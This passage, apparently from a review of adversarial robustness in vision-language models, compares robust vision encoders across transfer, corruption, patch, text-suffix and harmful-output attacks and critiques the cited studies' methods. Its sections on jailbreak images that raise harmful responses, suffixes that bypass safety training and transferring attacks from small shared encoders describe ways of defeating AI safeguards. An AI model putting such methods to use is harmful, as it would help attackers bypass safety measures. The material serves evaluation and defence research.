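A robust score at 4/255 measures how well a model holds up against an attacker who has its weights, can change every pixel slightly and leaves the question unchanged. Real attackers may lack the weights, or may not care whether anyone notices the change. Some of the studies above also tested their models against such attackers.

### Transfer between models

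Schlarmann and colleagues built adversarial COCO images against OpenFlamingo at 4/255. These images lowered LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score to 25.5 when it used the ordinary CLIP encoder, but with FARE⁴ it scored 108.8. Images built against the undefended LLaVA also lowered the undefended OpenFlamingo's score to 8.3.

Perturbations made for OpenFlamingo also work on LLaVA because both models receive the image only as CLIP features, so damage to those features affects both. But part of each perturbation is tuned to OpenFlamingo's own language model and probably has little effect on LLaVA. This may be one reason why attacking LLaVA directly lowers its score further.

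| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | Images from OpenFlamingo, 4/255 | Direct attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 102.5 | 30.3 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 93.5 | 35.3 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |

With each robust encoder, LLaVA scores higher on the transferred images than on clean ones, probably because the clean scores come from the full test set and the transfer scores from 500 images. The transferred images evidently did little or no damage, and the robust encoders rank in the same order on them as on clean images. FARE² comes first under transfer but trails FARE⁴ by ten points under direct attack. This transfer test therefore measured how well each encoder handles normal photographs more than how robust it is.

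A high score on transferred images is weak evidence of robustness, because each image is only one of those the budget allows and the attacker chose it to exploit a different encoder. The direct attack found much more harmful images for FARE⁴ within the same budget. The score of 108.8 applies to an attacker who prepares images on ordinary CLIP, unaware that the operator has switched to FARE⁴. But the FARE weights are public, so an attacker who suspects the switch can build images on FARE⁴ instead.

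Malik and colleagues measured transfer between four versions of LLaVA that differ in their vision encoder but use the same language model. The table shows COCO scores at 8/255.

| Images built against | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.49 | 117.26 | 108.43 | 110.40 |
| CLIP | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE⁴ | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
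| AdvXL-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

Sharing a language model hardly helps the attacker. Images built against CLIP ruin LLaVA's captions when it uses CLIP but barely affect the other three versions. This is consistent with Malik and colleagues' conclusion that transfer depends mostly on the encoder. Their claim that transfer is strong within each family of encoders fits less well, because images built against AdvXL-H lower FARE⁴'s score by 18% but lower the score of AdvXL-G, which is in the same family as AdvXL-H, by only 14%.

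Attacks transfer much better from FARE⁴ to CLIP than from CLIP to FARE⁴. Images built on FARE⁴ cut the score with CLIP by 65%, while images built on CLIP cut the score with FARE⁴ by 3%. A plausible explanation is that FARE⁴ has learned to ignore many of the faint patterns that mislead CLIP, so an attack on FARE⁴ has to change features that both encoders use. Images built on an ordinary encoder are therefore an especially easy test for a robust encoder.

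In a test at 16/255, Malik and colleagues used 100 images built against five ordinary encoders together. GPT-4 checked whether each description named the main object. LLaVA was 10 to 12 points more accurate with the AdvXLCLIP encoders than with the closest robust alternatives. That lead is also uncertain because the test used so few images. If two encoders gave different results on 30 of the 100 images, the margin of error for the gap between them would be about 11 points.

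### Fog, low contrast and other ordinary damage

Robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to bad weather or a poor camera. Malik and colleagues degraded images in 15 ordinary ways, each at five levels of severity, and measured what share of its score the model lost between the mildest level and the most severe. The table shows five of their results on COCO.

| Type of damage | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXLCLIP-L |
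|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Defocus blur | 26.6% | 61.4% | 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 31.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

FARE⁴ lost a larger share than CLIP under 13 of the 15 types of damage, and AdvXLCLIP-L did so under 10. Malik and colleagues emphasise that their encoders do better than other robust encoders, but ordinary CLIP often does better still.

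Adversarial training may explain the results for fog and low contrast. It makes an encoder less sensitive to small differences in colour values. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences that make up the picture, so the encoder may discard part of the content along with the noise. For an operator whose cameras work outdoors, the loss from fog could outweigh the added protection against attackers.

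### Larger budgets and harmful outputs

In tests of harmful outputs, the attacker looks for an image that makes the model more likely to give a response it should refuse. These tests use budgets of 16/255 and above, since the attacker is usually the user and doesn't need to hide the change. Schlarmann and colleagues built such images against LLaVA-1.5 with each of three encoders and combined them with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests produced a harmful response.

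| Budget | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

LLaVA responded harmfully to about a third of the requests even without an attack, so the increase under attack is more informative than the total. At 16/255, the attack added 12 harmful responses with CLIP and 2 with FARE⁴. At 64/255, it added 24 with CLIP and 10 with FARE⁴. FARE⁴ therefore gave some protection against perturbations far above the 4/255 limit used in its training, though the amount varied by subject. At 64/255, LLaVA responded harmfully to 9 of the 13 requests about crime with CLIP and 2 with FARE⁴, but to all 11 identity requests with CLIP and 9 with FARE⁴.

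Schlarmann and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that they may overestimate robustness, because attacks of this kind are still improving. Captioning results from Malik and colleagues support this warning. At 8/255, a single attack was enough to ruin LLaVA's COCO captions with ordinary CLIP, but with FARE⁴ a stronger ensemble of attacks did far more damage than the single attack. A stronger attack may also do more damage in the harmful-output test.

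In 2026, Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with about 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic text. They counted a response as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Budget | CLIP | FARE⁴ | Sim-CLIP⁴ | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial training of LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | 272 | 252 |
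| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | 271 | 261 |

FARE⁴ gave fewer than half as many toxic responses as CLIP at a budget of 16/255, but more than CLIP at 128/255. The two models based on AdvXLCLIP-L gave the fewest at every budget. Malik and colleagues conclude that visual robustness carries over to this kind of attack.

The results don't show how much of the toxicity the attack caused, because they include no count for unaltered images. If the last model already gave 190 toxic responses without an attack, its 196 at 16/255 would mean it was almost completely protected, but if it gave only 50, the attack would have caused most of the 196.

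The search was also too weak at the larger budgets, since the number of toxic responses with CLIP fell from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. A weak search could also explain the nearly constant counts for AdvXLCLIP-L.

The two studies also measure different harms. A toxicity classifier detects insults, threats and obscene language, so it could miss dangerous instructions written in a polite tone. A captioning score measures only whether the model still describes the image correctly, so it cannot be used to predict either study's counts.

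### Visible patches

A small ℓ∞ budget allows a slight change at every pixel, while a patch makes a large change in one place. A sticker that turns a black pixel white changes its colour values by 255/255. A robust score at 4/255 doesn't cover changes that large, so it gives no bound on the damage such a sticker can do.

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, tested patches with an attacker who sees only the model's written replies. The attack divides an image into 49 squares and alters at most four, or about 8% of the area. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, four squares contain 12,288 colour values. Changing each by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 33, more than five times the largest possible at 4/255. (The paper gives a limit of 16/255 for most experiments but also describes replacing squares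 with random noise, which would normally exceed it.)

Ai and colleagues measure how similar the model's reply is to the attacker's chosen text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat 0.8 as the threshold for success. With "Unknown" as the target, the similarity for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO captions rose from 0.479 on clean images to 0.841 on attacked ones. Three other open models of the same period, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, scored between 0.803 and 0.833 on attacked images. Blacking out the squares barely raised the similarity, so the pattern in the patch matters more than the content it covers.

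These averages don't show how many replies passed the threshold, so they aren't success rates. The main tests also used ordinary models, so they don't show whether FARE⁴ or AdvXLCLIP-L would resist a patch. Training on slight changes across the whole image doesn't prepare an encoder for a large change in one corner, but only a direct test could show how much protection remains.

### Changes to the text

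The pixel budget doesn't limit changes to the prompt either. An attacker who adds text to a request acts on the language model directly, and replacing the vision encoder doesn't change that model. So Schlarmann and colleagues limit their claims for FARE to the visual input. Zou and colleagues, cited in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found that automatically generated text added to a prompt could bypass the safety training of language models, including closed ones.

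The operator can also change the prompt as a defence. Malik and colleagues found that, under their ensemble attack at 8/255, new wording helped ordinary CLIP only slightly and the robust models more, the same pattern as in *Robust-LLaVA*. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the new prompt could optimise images for it, so a robust score applies only to the prompt used in the attack.

### Recent open models

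Most evidence about robust encoders in complete VLMs comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder. All the full-model scores given above for TeCoA, FARE and the AdvXL encoders come from versions of these two models. Malik and colleagues used OpenFlamingo to check whether their LLaVA results generalise, but it differs from LLaVA more in its language model and connecting layer than in its vision system. They also averaged clean and attacked scores, which makes the effect on robustness hard to see.

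Researchers have attacked several newer open models that lack robust encoders, including Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, as described earlier. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* covers four others, all small. Its targeted attack takes two randomly paired photographs and tries to make the model describe the first as if it were the second. The table shows success rates as judged by a language model.

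| Model | Untargeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

These budgets are well above 8/255, so the results don't show how the models would do under the small perturbations used for LLaVA. At these budgets, newer models remain easy to mislead when the attacker has the vision encoder's weights. The encoder accounts for only 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters, and developers sometimes use the same one in models of very different sizes. According to the paper, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model shares its encoder with the 3-billion-parameter version. An attacker could build images on the encoder with little compute and try them on the larger model, though the paper doesn't test this.

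Schlarmann and colleagues studied VLMs that keep CLIP frozen, such as LLaVA-1.5, but some later developers train the vision encoder along with the rest of the model. Because this changes the encoder, adversarial images built on the original CLIP may transfer less well to such a model, and a ready-made FARE encoder would fit it less well. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the new encoder once the whole model is trained, but they didn't test this.

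### Closed models

Outsiders can't compute gradients for a closed model, so they can't run the attacks used to measure LLaVA's robust scores and are limited to black-box attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues cite an early example, a successful attack on Google's Bard that used large perturbations.

Ai and colleagues tried their patches on two closed models, GPT-4V and Claude-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. The average similarity to the target text was 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude-3.5, compared with 0.814 for Qwen2-VL and 0.798 for InternVL. Both closed models' averages were below the paper's success threshold of 0.8. Without these models' scores on clean images, it is hard to say how far the patches moved their replies toward the target text.

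The number of queries such an attack needs is also unclear. Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 per image, but their stated settings imply up to 20,000 for a single square. An operator could plausibly notice and block someone who sends 20,000 variants of one photograph, but 200 would be much harder to spot.

The transfer test described earlier covers newer closed models: GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. High accuracy on that test would be weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker built the images to fool LLaVA and the closed models may use very different encoders. The closed models' developers have the weights, so they could run a strong white-box attack or let an outside evaluator run one.
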